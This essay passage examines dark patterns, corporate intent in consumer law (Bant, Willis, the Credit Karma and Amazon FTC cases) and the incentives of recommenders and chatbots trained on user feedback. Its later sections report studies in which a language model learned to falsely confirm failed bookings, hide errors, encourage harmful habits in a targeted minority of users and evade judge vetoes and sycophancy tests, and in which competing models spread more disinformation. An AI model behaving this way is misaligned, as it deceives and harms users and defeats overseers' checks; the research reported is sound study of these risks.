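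Both arguments are reasons to record intent, but neither requires putting it in the definition of a dark pattern. A database could store it in a separate field, with the evidence for it. For the two consent screens, the entries might look like this:

| Field | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Visible design | "Yes" where users expect "no" | The same |
| Effect on users | 5% press the wrong button | The same |
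| Benefit to the service | Three points more opt-ins | The same |
| Origin of the design | Drawn to exploit habit, according to a designer's message | Drawn to match another screen, then won an A/B test |
| What the company knew | Knew of the confusion from the start | No sign that anyone knew before release |

An outsider could fill in the first row and, with enough work, the second. The third might require an estimate or figures from the company. An outsider without internal documents should mark the last two "unknown", and most entries in a public database would probably have "unknown" in both. "Unknown" should not count as evidence of guilt or innocence, and it shouldn't stop anyone from calling the screen a dark pattern based on the first three rows.

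The entries also need dates. If the second company receives complaints in March, understands them in April and still has the same screen in June, its last row changes even though the screen does not. If a single label covered both design and motive, annotators would have to reclassify the unchanged screen, and an annotator with only the screenshot could not know that anything had happened.

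## What the law asks about: intent, knowledge or effect

The date on which a company learns what its screen does can matter in court. Fraud requires an intent to deceive, while much of consumer law covers misleading designs whatever anyone had in mind, and knowledge can affect the penalty. Four states of mind are enough to describe most of these differences. For the consent screen with the swapped buttons, they are:

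- aiming at deception, which means wanting users to press the wrong button
- knowing of it, which means keeping the screen in the knowledge that many users do so
- ignoring a known risk, which means suspecting that they might and releasing the screen without finding out
- failing to check, which means never considering the possibility when a careful team would have

Lawyers usually call ignoring a known risk recklessness, and failing to check negligence.

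### When each employee knows only part of the story

Suppose a designer swaps the buttons to match another screen and then moves to a different project. An analyst sees opt-ins rise from 20% to 23% but doesn't know what changed on the screen. A manager reads a one-line summary and approves the release. A month later, a support worker answers thirty emails from people asking why they are getting a newsletter.

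None of these four intended to deceive anyone or knew of any deception. The designer and the manager failed to check. The analyst may have ignored a risk if she thought the jump was suspiciously large for a layout change. The support worker has the best evidence of confusion but has never heard of the test.

Courts deciding what a company intended have traditionally looked for one person whose mind counts as the company's. *Catching the corporate conscience*, by the Australian law professor Elise Bant, describes the strict English version, under which only the board and a few very senior officers qualify. That works for a small firm whose owner makes every decision, but in a large company the people who run A/B tests are far too junior to count.

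Other rules cover more junior people. Some Australian statutes, for example, treat the state of mind of the employee who did the act as the company's own. But Bant and Faugno (2024), in *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality*, object that all these rules still depend on finding a particular person who was at fault. Companies then benefit when information does not reach the people whose knowledge would count. They note that the boards of corporate wrongdoers often readily admit they knew nothing.

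A court could instead add together what the employees knew. Bant and Faugno reject simple addition because a company is not the sum of its staff. Addition raises another problem in the consent screen example, where the designer knew that the buttons had moved, the analyst knew that opt-ins had risen, and the support worker knew about the complaints. Anyone with all three facts would have suspected that the new layout was confusing people, but nobody had all three. Adding them together would give the company the evidence for a conclusion that no one in it had drawn.

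### Reading intent from a company's systems

Bant proposes judging a company's intentions by what it does repeatedly instead of what its employees were thinking, a model she calls "systems intentionality". A company has no natural mind, so it has to act through systems, policies and practices, which she argues both reveal and embody its intentions.

Her main illustration is a cook who claims to be following a cake recipe but makes pancakes. The first few times, this may be a mistake. If the cook keeps following the same steps, and especially if she starts selling the pancakes, she is using a pancake recipe, whatever she calls it. We can tell this without reading her mind, even if a food processor does some of the work.

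Bant derives several states of mind from a system in this way:

- A company that operates a system intends the conduct that the system consists of.
- It may also intend a result, if the system is suited to producing that result and always or usually does.
- It knows the main features of the system, since it could hardly operate the system otherwise.
- It is reckless if it unreasonably carries on in spite of an obvious risk, or after repeated harm that it has done nothing to investigate or put right.

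A company can still show that it made a mistake, for instance because a step in the process failed. But on Bant's account (2025, in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*), the company has to prove this if the system ran as designed.

Bant applies the model to AMP, an Australian financial group whose automated systems charged dead customers for life insurance and financial advice between 2015 and 2019. The software worked as designed, so she does not accept "systems error" as an explanation. AMP knew that its customers would die but had no working mechanism to stop the fees when they did. She considers the inference of intent "irresistible" for the period after AMP learned of the problem and kept the system running. This is her analysis, not a court's. Australia's financial regulator had dropped a related criminal case, and its civil claim was still pending when she wrote.

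How the model treats A/B testing depends on whether the system is the released consent screen or the whole testing programme. The screen looks like a pancake recipe because it reliably produces the same result, signing up about 400 in every 10,000 people by mistake, week after week. Most of the programme's tests find nothing and only some of its winners confuse anyone, so the programme does not usually produce confusion, and a court could hardly infer that the company ran it for that purpose. Recklessness would be easier to show if the company had no means of catching confusing winners and carried on after complaints. Bant accepts that courts have to define the system at a level of generality that suits the legal question, but for A/B tests that choice could decide the case.

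She also suggests that a lack of effective checks arguably reflects an intentional decision not to care about accuracy. That is plausible for a financial group with decades of experience, whose customers will all eventually die. The inference seems too hasty for a small shop that never thought of auditing its A/B tests, because it treats an oversight as a decision.

In an older Australian case, the court drew a stronger inference. National Exchange sent shareholders unsolicited offers to buy their shares for much less than they were worth. The second page of the offer gave a correct range of values, but 257 people accepted anyway. The court concluded that the company had set out to take advantage of inexperienced shareholders. Bant adds that its business model could be profitable only if such people existed. The same reasoning applies to the consent screen, whose whole gain came from people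 who pressed the wrong button. But National Exchange must have understood from the start where its profit would come from, while the team with the consent screen would first have to find out where its gain came from.

Bant's model has some judicial support. In *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the High Court of Australia considered a training college that had removed two controls on its enrolment process. The law firm Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability* explains that the controls were there to reduce the known risk of students being exploited. The judges unanimously found that the college had acted unconscionably and that its chief executive was liable as an accessory. A company that drops a guardrail metric because it keeps blocking profitable variants would be in a similar position,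 since it would have known what the guardrail was for.

Two of the seven judges, Michelle Gordon and James Edelman, separately used reasoning consistent with Bant's model, though Bant acknowledges that the endorsement was partial. The two judges may also differ on how a system can arise. Edelman referred to systems built with the authority of senior people, whereas Gordon accepted that a system can grow out of everyday practice. A team that releases every test winner out of habit, without anyone senior having approved the practice, would fit Gordon's description better. In England and Wales, the Law Commission considered the model in 2022 but did not recommend immediate reform based on it. It suggested that legislators might try the model in specific offences.

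### Rules that do not require intent

Much of consumer law avoids the search for a corporate mind by making intent unnecessary. Willis, in *Deception by Design*, explains that the difficulty of proving intent was one reason why most statutes on deceptive business practices leave it out. The main rules for dark patterns in the United States and the European Union treat it as follows:

| Rule | What it covers | Role of intent |
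|---|---|---|
| Common-law fraud in the US | Dealings in general | Required |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Deceptive business practices | Not required |
| California's privacy regulations, section 7004 | Screens on which people make privacy choices | A factor, but not decisive |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms such as marketplaces and social networks | Not required |
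| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | AI systems that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to | Not required for the effect, less clear for the technique |

Dickinson explains that a design is unlawful under the Federal Trade Commission Act if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, even by accident. He thinks a confusingly worded screen could meet this standard if a significant number of users are likely to misread it. People could disagree about whether one user in twenty is a significant number, so it is not certain that the consent screen would be unlawful.

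California's Section 7004 comes closest to covering the four states of mind. An interface is a dark pattern if it has the effect of substantially subverting or impairing people's choices, and the business's intent is a factor to consider. A business that did not intend the effect may still be responsible for a dark pattern if it knows of the effect and does not fix the interface. "Deliberate ignorance" also counts against it. The section does not mention a business that failed to check. On one reading, the general test already covers that business because it depends only on effect. But then it is unclear why the section mentions knowledge, and a company's lawyers could argue that an effect nobody knew about should count for less.

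Deliberate ignorance is worse than a failure to check because it requires some suspicion. A manager who has never thought about whether users are confused has failed to check, but one who cancels a user survey because she fears the results is deliberately ignorant.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The word "operating" covers a company that keeps a misleading screen after an A/B test, as well as one that designs it. Recital 67, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes dark patterns as practices that impair choice "either on purpose or in effect". Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no obligations. Article 25 does not apply to practices that EU law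 on unfair commercial practices or data protection already covers, so data protection law would probably govern the consent screen.

The AI Act's prohibition is harder to apply to unintended manipulation. It covers AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques "with the objective, or the effect of" materially distorting people's behaviour. The word "effect" suggests that intent isn't required, but it isn't obvious how a technique can be purposefully manipulative if nobody intended the manipulation. Under Recital 29, the provider need not have intended to cause significant harm. In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission goes further and accepts that the prohibition can apply to a system that has learned manipulative techniques in training without its provider intending this. The harm must still be significant, so a design that only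 leaves people with an unwanted newsletter is not prohibited.

The Commission has also planned a Digital Fairness Act, which would add consumer rules on dark patterns. In its 2026 work programme, the Commission scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of that year.

A company's state of mind can still matter after a court or regulator has decided that a design is unlawful. Bant and Faugno point out that it affects whether regulators bring a case, how they settle it and how large a penalty they seek. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, for example, a court can impose civil penalties for breaking one of the agency's rules only if the company knew that its conduct was unlawful or the circumstances fairly imply that it did.

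### Credit Karma's "pre-approved" offers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used A/B tests as evidence of what a company knew. Its complaint against the credit services company Credit Karma concerned credit card offers that told people they were "pre-approved" or had "90% odds". The alleged conduct ran from February 2018 to April 2021, according to Finextra's *FTC fines Credit Karma $3m over false pre-approved offers*. The FTC alleged that lenders turned down almost a third of applicants for some of these offers. That is about three times the rate that 90% odds would imply. Applying could also lower a person's credit score, even if the lender refused the card.

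*Credit Karma's $3 million fine for alleged false pre-approvals finalized* (American Banker) reports that in Credit Karma's wording tests, pre-approval offers got more clicks than offers describing the odds of approval as "excellent". The FTC cited these results to argue that Credit Karma knew its claims gave people a false sense of certainty.

The test results alone do not prove that the company knew it was misleading people. They show that the wording changed what people did, but "pre-approved" might have won partly because it is shorter or more familiar. To know that the certainty it implied was false, the company also had to know how often lenders refused these customers. To know that people had believed the claim, it needed evidence of what they thought. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC enters into consent order with Credit Karma* (2022) describes such evidence in the complaint. Credit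 Karma had received complaints and, in its training materials, had anticipated questions from "pre-approved" customers whose applications had failed. Together with the test results, this makes a much stronger case for knowledge.

Credit Karma settled, so these allegations were not proved in court, and the FTC's acceptance of the settlement is not a finding that all of them were true. The consent order requires the company to pay $3 million for affected consumers and to stop making deceptive claims about approval. After a public comment period, the FTC announced that its commissioners had approved the final order 4–0.

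The order also requires Credit Karma to preserve its records of user research, including A/B tests, surveys and session recordings, according to an FTC press release (2022). This prevents the company from deleting test reports that could be used as evidence in the future. The order doesn't cover companies that have never faced a case, and they can still benefit from keeping poor records.

The Credit Karma case is not a clear example of unintended manipulation, because whoever writes "pre-approved" knows what it means, unlike the effect of swapping two buttons. The FTC also described the practice in terms of intent, even though a charge of deception doesn't require it. Its complaint, as quoted by Consumer Finance Monitor, used "dark patterns" to mean interfaces designed "to trick consumers".

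### Amazon Prime

The FTC's case against Amazon produced allegations, a court finding and a settlement, each covering different things. In its 2023 complaint, the agency alleged that Amazon had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made the membership hard to cancel. It also alleged that Amazon's leadership had slowed or rejected changes that would have made cancelling easier, because those changes would have reduced revenue. If this is true, the problem goes well beyond a failure to check the design's effects, because leaders who rejected changes for that reason must have known that the existing process kept people paying.

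In September 2025, shortly before the trial, a federal judge made a narrower finding, that Amazon had broken a law on online subscriptions by collecting customers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. This violation depends on the order of the steps, so the judge didn't have to decide what anyone had intended.

The parties settled a few days into the trial for $2.5 billion, made up of $1 billion in civil penalties and $1.5 billion in refunds. Amazon did not admit wrongdoing. The jury never decided whether the company had made cancellation difficult on purpose, and the size of the settlement doesn't show whether it had, because companies also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

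### How a test record creates knowledge

The consent screen can illustrate how a company might innocently release a misleading design and later keep it knowingly, although neither case shows this happening. Suppose 10,000 new users see the released screen each week, and 400 of them sign up by mistake. In the eighth week, someone connects the complaints with the layout and runs a short survey, which confirms that one user in twenty pressed the wrong button. If the company removes the screen at once, about 3,200 people will have signed up by mistake, all before it knew of the problem. If it waits another twelve weeks, 4,800 more people will sign up by mistake while the company knows.

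The survey is decisive because it shows that the extra opt-ins were mistakes. Without it, the company would have only a favourable test result and some complaints. In that case, the support worker's emails might show that the company had ignored a risk, depending on how many there were and who read them.

If only knowledge counts, companies have an incentive not to run the survey, because running it exposes them to liability that a competitor with the same screen and no survey avoids. California's provision on deliberate ignorance removes some of the competitor's advantage, but only if a regulator can show that the competitor suspected a problem.

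### Willis on personalised deception

Willis argues that automated design will defeat even laws that don't require intent. She writes that when deceiving consumers is profitable, algorithms that optimise only for profit will "inevitably" do so. "Inevitably" is somewhat too strong, since a company may happen to test no misleading variants, but the prediction is reasonable over many rounds of testing.

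She identifies evidence as the obstacle. In most of these cases, lawyers do not have to prove intent to mislead, but emails or testimony that reveal it are very persuasive. When software has designed a page, there may be no such evidence because nobody intended to mislead. The lawyers then have to show that the page itself misleads people. Usually they ask a judge or jury how a reasonable consumer would understand it, consult an expert, or run an experiment in which some participants see the page and others don't.

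All these methods depend on having one page to examine. A system that personalises its designs may show thousands of versions, each chosen for people who are likely to respond to it at a particular moment. Researchers can't easily recruit participants who resemble those people in the ways that matter, or recreate the circumstances in which, for example, a tired parent saw an offer late at night. They also can't test every version, and Willis thinks testing even a representative sample would be impractical.

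She offers two remedies that courts could adopt without new legislation. The first is a presumption that a business caused its customers' false beliefs if the beliefs concerned facts that mattered to the transaction and the business profited from them. A false belief that no transaction has taken place would count. The business could rebut the presumption by showing that the beliefs came from somewhere else. The second remedy would treat profiting from customers' confusion as an unfair practice in itself, whatever the source of the confusion.

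Both remedies focus on customers rather than pages, which makes proof much easier. Suppose a shopping app shows 5,000 versions of its consent screen. Testing each version on 100 people would take 500,000 participants. If the overall results match the invented example, about 17% of subscribers (400 of every 2,300) signed up by mistake. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen subscribers would estimate that share to within two or three percentage points, however many versions there were.

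Such a survey has weaknesses. People forget what they agreed to, and some who wanted the emails at the time may now say they didn't. Even a perfectly clear screen leaves a few customers with false beliefs, so courts would need a rough estimate of that number. The survey also can't show which version misled people, although Willis's remedies don't require anyone to prove that.

Like Bant, Willis puts the burden of explanation on the company. This seems fair where the company holds the test results and the logs of what each user saw. In Willis's view, this burden would also give businesses a reason to program their algorithms to keep customers' beliefs accurate and to pursue profit only within that limit.

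### Honest mistakes and the incentive to test

A standard based on effect can treat an honest mistake like a deliberate trick, which may seem unfair. Separating correction from punishment partly addresses this. An order to fix the screen and delete the mistaken sign-ups takes away only what the company gained from users' errors. A large fine expresses blame, so it makes sense to reserve it for companies that intended the effect, knew of it or ignored a risk.

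Correction can still be expensive for a small company. Deciding what to correct can also be hard. Yi and Li found in their review that dark patterns are difficult to regulate partly because clear, actionable harm is hard to identify. One unwanted newsletter, for example, does very little damage, even if 400 people receive it.

In *Designing a Pattern, Darkly*, Hurwitz (2020) argues that the worst dark patterns almost certainly break existing consumer law, and that regulators should use this law before adopting broader rules. Beyond that, he would let the market and the design profession continue to develop. His position does not imply that regulators should have to prove intent, because US deception law does not require it. Willis's remedies are also meant to work within existing law, although a presumption against the business would extend it considerably.

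Effect standards could also discourage testing. Some tests would be no great loss, but it would be a problem if companies stopped checking whether users understand their screens. A simple calculation shows when they would want to check. Let c be the chance that a winning variant is confusing, G the profit from keeping a confusing variant, F the penalty for it, q the chance that the company has to pay this penalty, and s the cost of a survey that reliably detects confusion. Under an effect standard, running the survey and dropping confusing winners pays if

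$$c\,(qF - G) > s$$

Suppose c is 20%, G is $50,000, F is $1 million and s is $5,000. The survey pays for itself if q is above 7.5%. If q is lower, a company that cares only about money will skip the survey and accept the risk. If the penalty applies only to companies that knew about the confusion, a company can avoid it by not checking. The survey would then cost the company $5,000, plus an average of $10,000 in lost profit from the variants it rules out, and bring no financial gain. So a knowledge standard discourages this kind of checking more than an effect standard does.

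The objection is stronger for the A/B test itself. In the original experiment, 400 people signed up by mistake before anyone could have known that the layout was confusing. If the law penalised companies for those sign-ups, it would discourage the experiment that could have revealed the problem, and cautious companies might release new designs without testing them. Regulators could avoid this by not penalising a company that checks a winning variant for confusion and promptly withdraws it if it finds any.

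## Recommenders and language models trained on user responses

A company can check whether a consent screen that won an A/B test confuses people, and withdraw it if so, because there is only one screen to examine. Many recommenders and some chatbots learn a policy that adapts to each user, so there is no single version to check, and two people may get opposite answers to the same question.

Like an A/B test, this training selects on a proxy, such as clicks or thumbs-up ratings. But a policy can profit from behaviour that would lose an A/B test. Suppose that a share p of users rate a harmful reply g points higher than a good one, and everyone else rates it l points lower. If all users get the same reply, switching to the harmful one changes the average rating by

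$$pg - (1-p)\,l$$

If a harmful reply raises scores by 3 points among 2% of users and lowers them by 3 points among the rest, giving it to everyone lowers the average by 2.88 points, so it is rejected. A policy that can tell the two groups apart gives the harmful reply only to the 2%, which raises the average by 0.06 points. The majority's dislike of the reply protects the minority only as long as everyone gets the same version.

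### When changing the user pays

A system rewarded over several visits can also gain by changing what people want. In the following invented example, a recommender shows a user one item on each of two visits, either a science article or an angry political clip. Watching the clip makes people keener on clips and less patient with articles, so the chance of a click on the second visit depends on the first:

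| | Chance of a click on an article | Chance of a click on a clip |
|---|---|---|
| First visit | 50% | 40% |
| Second visit, after an article | 50% | 40% |
| Second visit, after a clip | 30% | 80% |

A recommender that maximises only the next click shows an article both times and gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 click on average. One that maximises total clicks shows a clip both times and gets 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 clicks on average.

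To write this more generally, let $u_1$ be the user's tastes on the first visit, $a_1$ the item shown, and $r(u, a)$ the chance that a user with tastes u clicks on item a. The user's tastes on the second visit, $u_2$, depend on both $u_1$ and $a_1$. The recommender chooses its two items to maximise

$$r(u_1, a_1) + \gamma\, r(u_2, a_2)$$

where γ is the weight on the second visit. The incentive to change the user exists because $a_1$ affects $u_2$. In the example, starting with a clip pays if 0.4 + 0.8γ is greater than 0.5 + 0.5γ, which is true whenever γ is above one third. Nobody has to program a preference for anger into the system.

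*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines how an algorithm's own predictions or behaviour can change the data it later receives. One example is a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can rise because it has learned more about its users, or because its recommendations have changed who its users are or what they click on. The designers want only the first. The paper calls an incentive "hidden" when the system behaves as if it did not exist, and warns that changing the learning algorithm or the training procedure can cause the system to start acting on it.

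An ordinary A/B test could have that effect. Suppose a company trains two recommenders to maximise only the next click, and one happens to show more clips while the other shows more articles. In a one-visit test, the article recommender wins by 50 clicks to 40 for every 100 users. In a two-visit test, the clip recommender wins by 120 to 100. Longer tests can show whether annoyed users leave, but they also reward a system for changing the users who stay.

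It is hard to say when such a change is bad, because the user may sincerely prefer what the recommender has led her to like. Two articles are worth more than two clips by her tastes on the first visit (1 click against 0.8), but less by her tastes after a clip (0.6 against 1.6).

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating these changes before a recommender goes live and penalising those that fall outside a range of "safe shifts". They judge safety against baselines that include people's initial preferences and the preferences they would develop under random recommendations. In the two-visit example with γ = 1, the clips get 0.2 more clicks, so any penalty above 0.2 for turning the user into a clip-watcher would remove their advantage. When the researchers tested the method, systems trained with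 a penalty stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than those trained without one.

Nobody can observe a person's preferences directly, so the method needs a model of how preferences lead to choices, and with a poor model it would penalise the wrong changes. Deciding which shifts are safe is also a value judgement, because people may welcome some changes in their tastes.

### A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings

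*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model would learn to manipulate people if training rewarded it for winning users' approval. Developers have usually paid annotators to rate a model's answers, but ratings from ordinary users cost nothing, and optimising for them fits a company's interest in keeping people on its service.

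The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta that had already had safety training, and repeated the following steps:

1. Simulate thousands of conversations between the current model and users played by another language model.
2. Have a language model rate the replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view.
3. Label the top sixteenth of conversations "thumbs up" and the bottom sixteenth "thumbs down", and discard the rest.
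4. Update the model so that replies like those in the first group become more likely and replies like those in the second become less likely.

The update method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, works with separate good and bad examples, so nobody has to compare two answers to the same question. The conversations covered four situations, with about 128,000 different openings:

| Situation | What the simulated user wants | What the model learned to do |
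|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | A flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket | Hide the fact that the booking failed |
| Action advice | Help deciding whether to take a risk, such as skipping medication | Leave out the dangers so that the user goes ahead |
| Political questions | The chatbot's opinion on a disputed subject | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

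Before this training, the model behaved almost entirely properly, except in some of its action advice. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in three Gemma-2 models from Google, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion.

In the booking conversations, the reservation software always returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give low ratings when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model told a couple planning an anniversary dinner that it had "successfully booked" their table at a rooftop restaurant, although the error message included an instruction not to give false information. At other times it ignored the error and asked for more details, or suggested that the user might not want to book after all. A real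 couple would learn that they had no reservation when they arrived at the restaurant, long after they had rated the conversation.

The action-advice conversations resemble the two-visit example. A simulated user first asks whether to do something risky, and the model's answer affects whether she does it. Users who go ahead have a good experience and tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model can raise its later ratings by encouraging users to take the risk.

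These conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but the training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. Their study is therefore evidence that a model can learn to exploit people's existing weaknesses and influence a single decision, but not that it can gradually change someone's tastes over weeks.

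### Finding the 2%

In the first experiments, all the users rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for therapy conversations, where many people would prefer honest advice, so they divided the simulated patients into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings when the model encouraged their habit, and the others gave high ratings when it helped them appropriately. The model received notes on each patient, which implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

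Even when only 2% of the patients were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to treat the other 98% properly. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of Mateo, a chef who has shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. The two send identical messages and differ only in their character notes, which describe one as independent and the other as gullible. The model praised the independent Mateo for admitting the harm his anger caused and offered to explore the reasons for it. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were to blame and that his wife should be more submissive.

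The share of users who were gameable made almost no difference to how much harm those users received, according to the researchers' blog post of the same title. They suggest that the number of gameable examples matters more than the share, just as a model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up a tiny part of its training text. If so, a large service would be at greater risk than a small one, since 2% of ten million users is 200,000 people.

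Further experiments, in which half the users were gameable, show that even an arbitrary clue can be enough. In one, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. The gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target people who liked red. In another, both groups began with identical messages and the model had no notes, so it could only tell them apart by how they continued the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of the conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

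With ambiguous clues, such a model would probably do less harm if gameable users were rare. A harmful reply raises the expected rating only if

$$qg > (1-q)\,l$$

where q is the probability that this particular user is gameable, given everything the model has seen. If the gain and the loss are equal, q has to exceed one half. When half of all users are gameable, any clue pointing that way is enough. When 2% are, the clue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. Notes implying that someone is gullible can be that informative in a simulation where another language model wrote them for this purpose. Real users give less obvious clues, although a chatbot that remembers months of conversation would have far more of them.

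### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried adding examples of harmless behaviour to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour fell only slightly.

They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. In one version of this veto, GPT-4o-mini judged conversations against written principles. In another, it graded harm on a five-point scale, and in a third, they used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best and none solved the problem.

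The vetoes failed in two ways. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge identified and removed most of the harmful replies. The model still learned the harmful behaviour from the milder replies that remained, because the slightly worse ones got higher ratings. By the end of the therapy training, the judge was removing almost every conversation. The researchers conclude that removing all the harmful examples may not be enough if ratings still favour the more harmful of two acceptable replies.

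In the booking conversations, the judge stopped the model from learning to give false confirmations, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead. One user who wanted a weekend pass for a film festival had mentioned that the subtitles might be distracting. After the booking failed, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning the error. The judge had access to the error message, and its instructions called hiding errors from the user a form of deception, yet it often let such replies through.

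This is arguably worse than the original behaviour, because users eventually discover a false confirmation, but a user who decides against the festival may never learn that the booking failed. Carroll, in the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, compares the process to whack-a-mole. Removing one form of manipulation leaves the incentive in place, so another form appears that may be harder to detect.

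### Tests that missed the behaviour

Standard safety tests did not reliably pick out the harmful models. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. One measures how far the accuracy of a model's answers shifts when the user states an opinion, and the other how far its feedback on a piece of work depends on whether the user likes it or wrote it. A third test gives the chance that at least one of 25 attempts to finish a sentence is toxic. These are the scores in the conference version of the paper (2025), where higher is worse:

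| Model | Sycophantic answers | Sycophantic feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on feedback | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with harmless examples added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
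| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The model that targeted 2% of its patients scored slightly better than the original. The model trained with harmless examples scored better than both, although it still encouraged harmful habits. A company that relied on these tests would have concluded that adding harmless examples had worked.

This is probably because the test questions did not come from people who resembled the gameable users. The researchers guess that the scores would be much worse if each question came with a note describing a gullible user. But an outside tester would not know which notes to add, because they would not know that a preference for red mattered.

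The models' own explanations don't settle whether the policy intends anything either, because they may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before each reply, it usually justified harmful advice as being good for the user. In one deliberately extreme case, the model's notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill this user, yet only one of 20 responses advised him not to take it.

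### Users built to be exploited

One objection is that the experimenters built the result into the setup. In the overspending conversations, for example, they told the rating model that a gameable user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", and training on those ratings produced a chatbot that did so. Similarly, the booking software never worked, and the simulated users who took risks were happy with the result. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the setup are unrealistic.

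They reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it would. Even with these ratings, the outcome was not guaranteed, because the model started with safety training that discouraged harmful replies and had to come across better-rated replies by chance. They also point out that a few gameable users are enough to produce the behaviour. The result is therefore worth taking seriously if it is plausible that a small minority of users would reward a chatbot for approving of their drinking.

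This reply is strongest for the booking conversations, because a user doesn't have to be gullible to thank an assistant for a confirmation that looks real, and weaker for the therapy conversations. The simulated ratings followed a fixed instruction and covered every conversation, whereas real users rarely press the thumbs-up button and press it for many reasons, so the signal from a small minority would be much noisier. More data would compensate for the noise, but the simulation can't show how much more. The experiments therefore establish that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation when the feedback rewards it, but they don't show how strongly real feedback rewards it.

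Paid annotators can also be fooled, but training on their ratings gives a model less opportunity to target individuals. The model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

### Competing for sales, votes and engagement

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied models that compete for an audience. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. They gave the models real product descriptions, biographies or news articles as the source of facts and instructed them to stay truthful.

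For each item, a model wrote two messages and 20 simulated people chose between them. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the message that the majority preferred. A second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then had another model, GPT-4o, check new messages for problems. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem:

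| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen, winners only | Qwen, text feedback | Llama before | Llama, winners only | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
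| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's social media posts. One such post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. In the sales task, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Populism differs from these examples because an attack on the "radical progressive left" may be divisive without deceiving anyone.

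Some of the increases are too small to mean much individually. El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 new items per task. If GPT-4o checked one message for each item, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to at most 15, which could easily be due to chance. The increase in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much too large to be due to chance. The results are more convincing together than most are separately, since 18 of the 20 figures after training are higher than the starting ones. The 20 results are not independent, however, because the two training methods share the same starting model. In the two exceptions, Llama's social media disinformation fell while its posts became more popular.

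Winning and deceiving are also less closely linked than the word "bargain" suggests. The trained Qwen won only 50.1% or 50.5% of sales contests against its untrained version, depending on the training method, so its extra misrepresentation brought almost no advantage. Llama won about 56% of its contests with a much smaller relative increase in misrepresentation. This is hard to see in the abstract, which pairs Llama's sales gain under one training method with its rise in misrepresentation under the other. Training another model on randomly chosen messages would help show how much of the increase in misrepresentation comes from selecting winning messages and how much from retraining itself.

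Deception can't account for most of Llama's improvement in sales. Text feedback raised its win rate by 5.9 percentage points and its rate of misrepresentation by 0.3. If GPT-4o detected all the misleading pitches, at least 5.6 points of the gain came from something else, even if every additional misleading pitch turned a certain loss into a win. By the same calculation, disinformation could account for a larger share of the gain for Qwen's social media posts, at most 3.1 of 7.5 points. In terms of the earlier selection model, the audience mostly rewarded something other than confusion, but confusion also increased.

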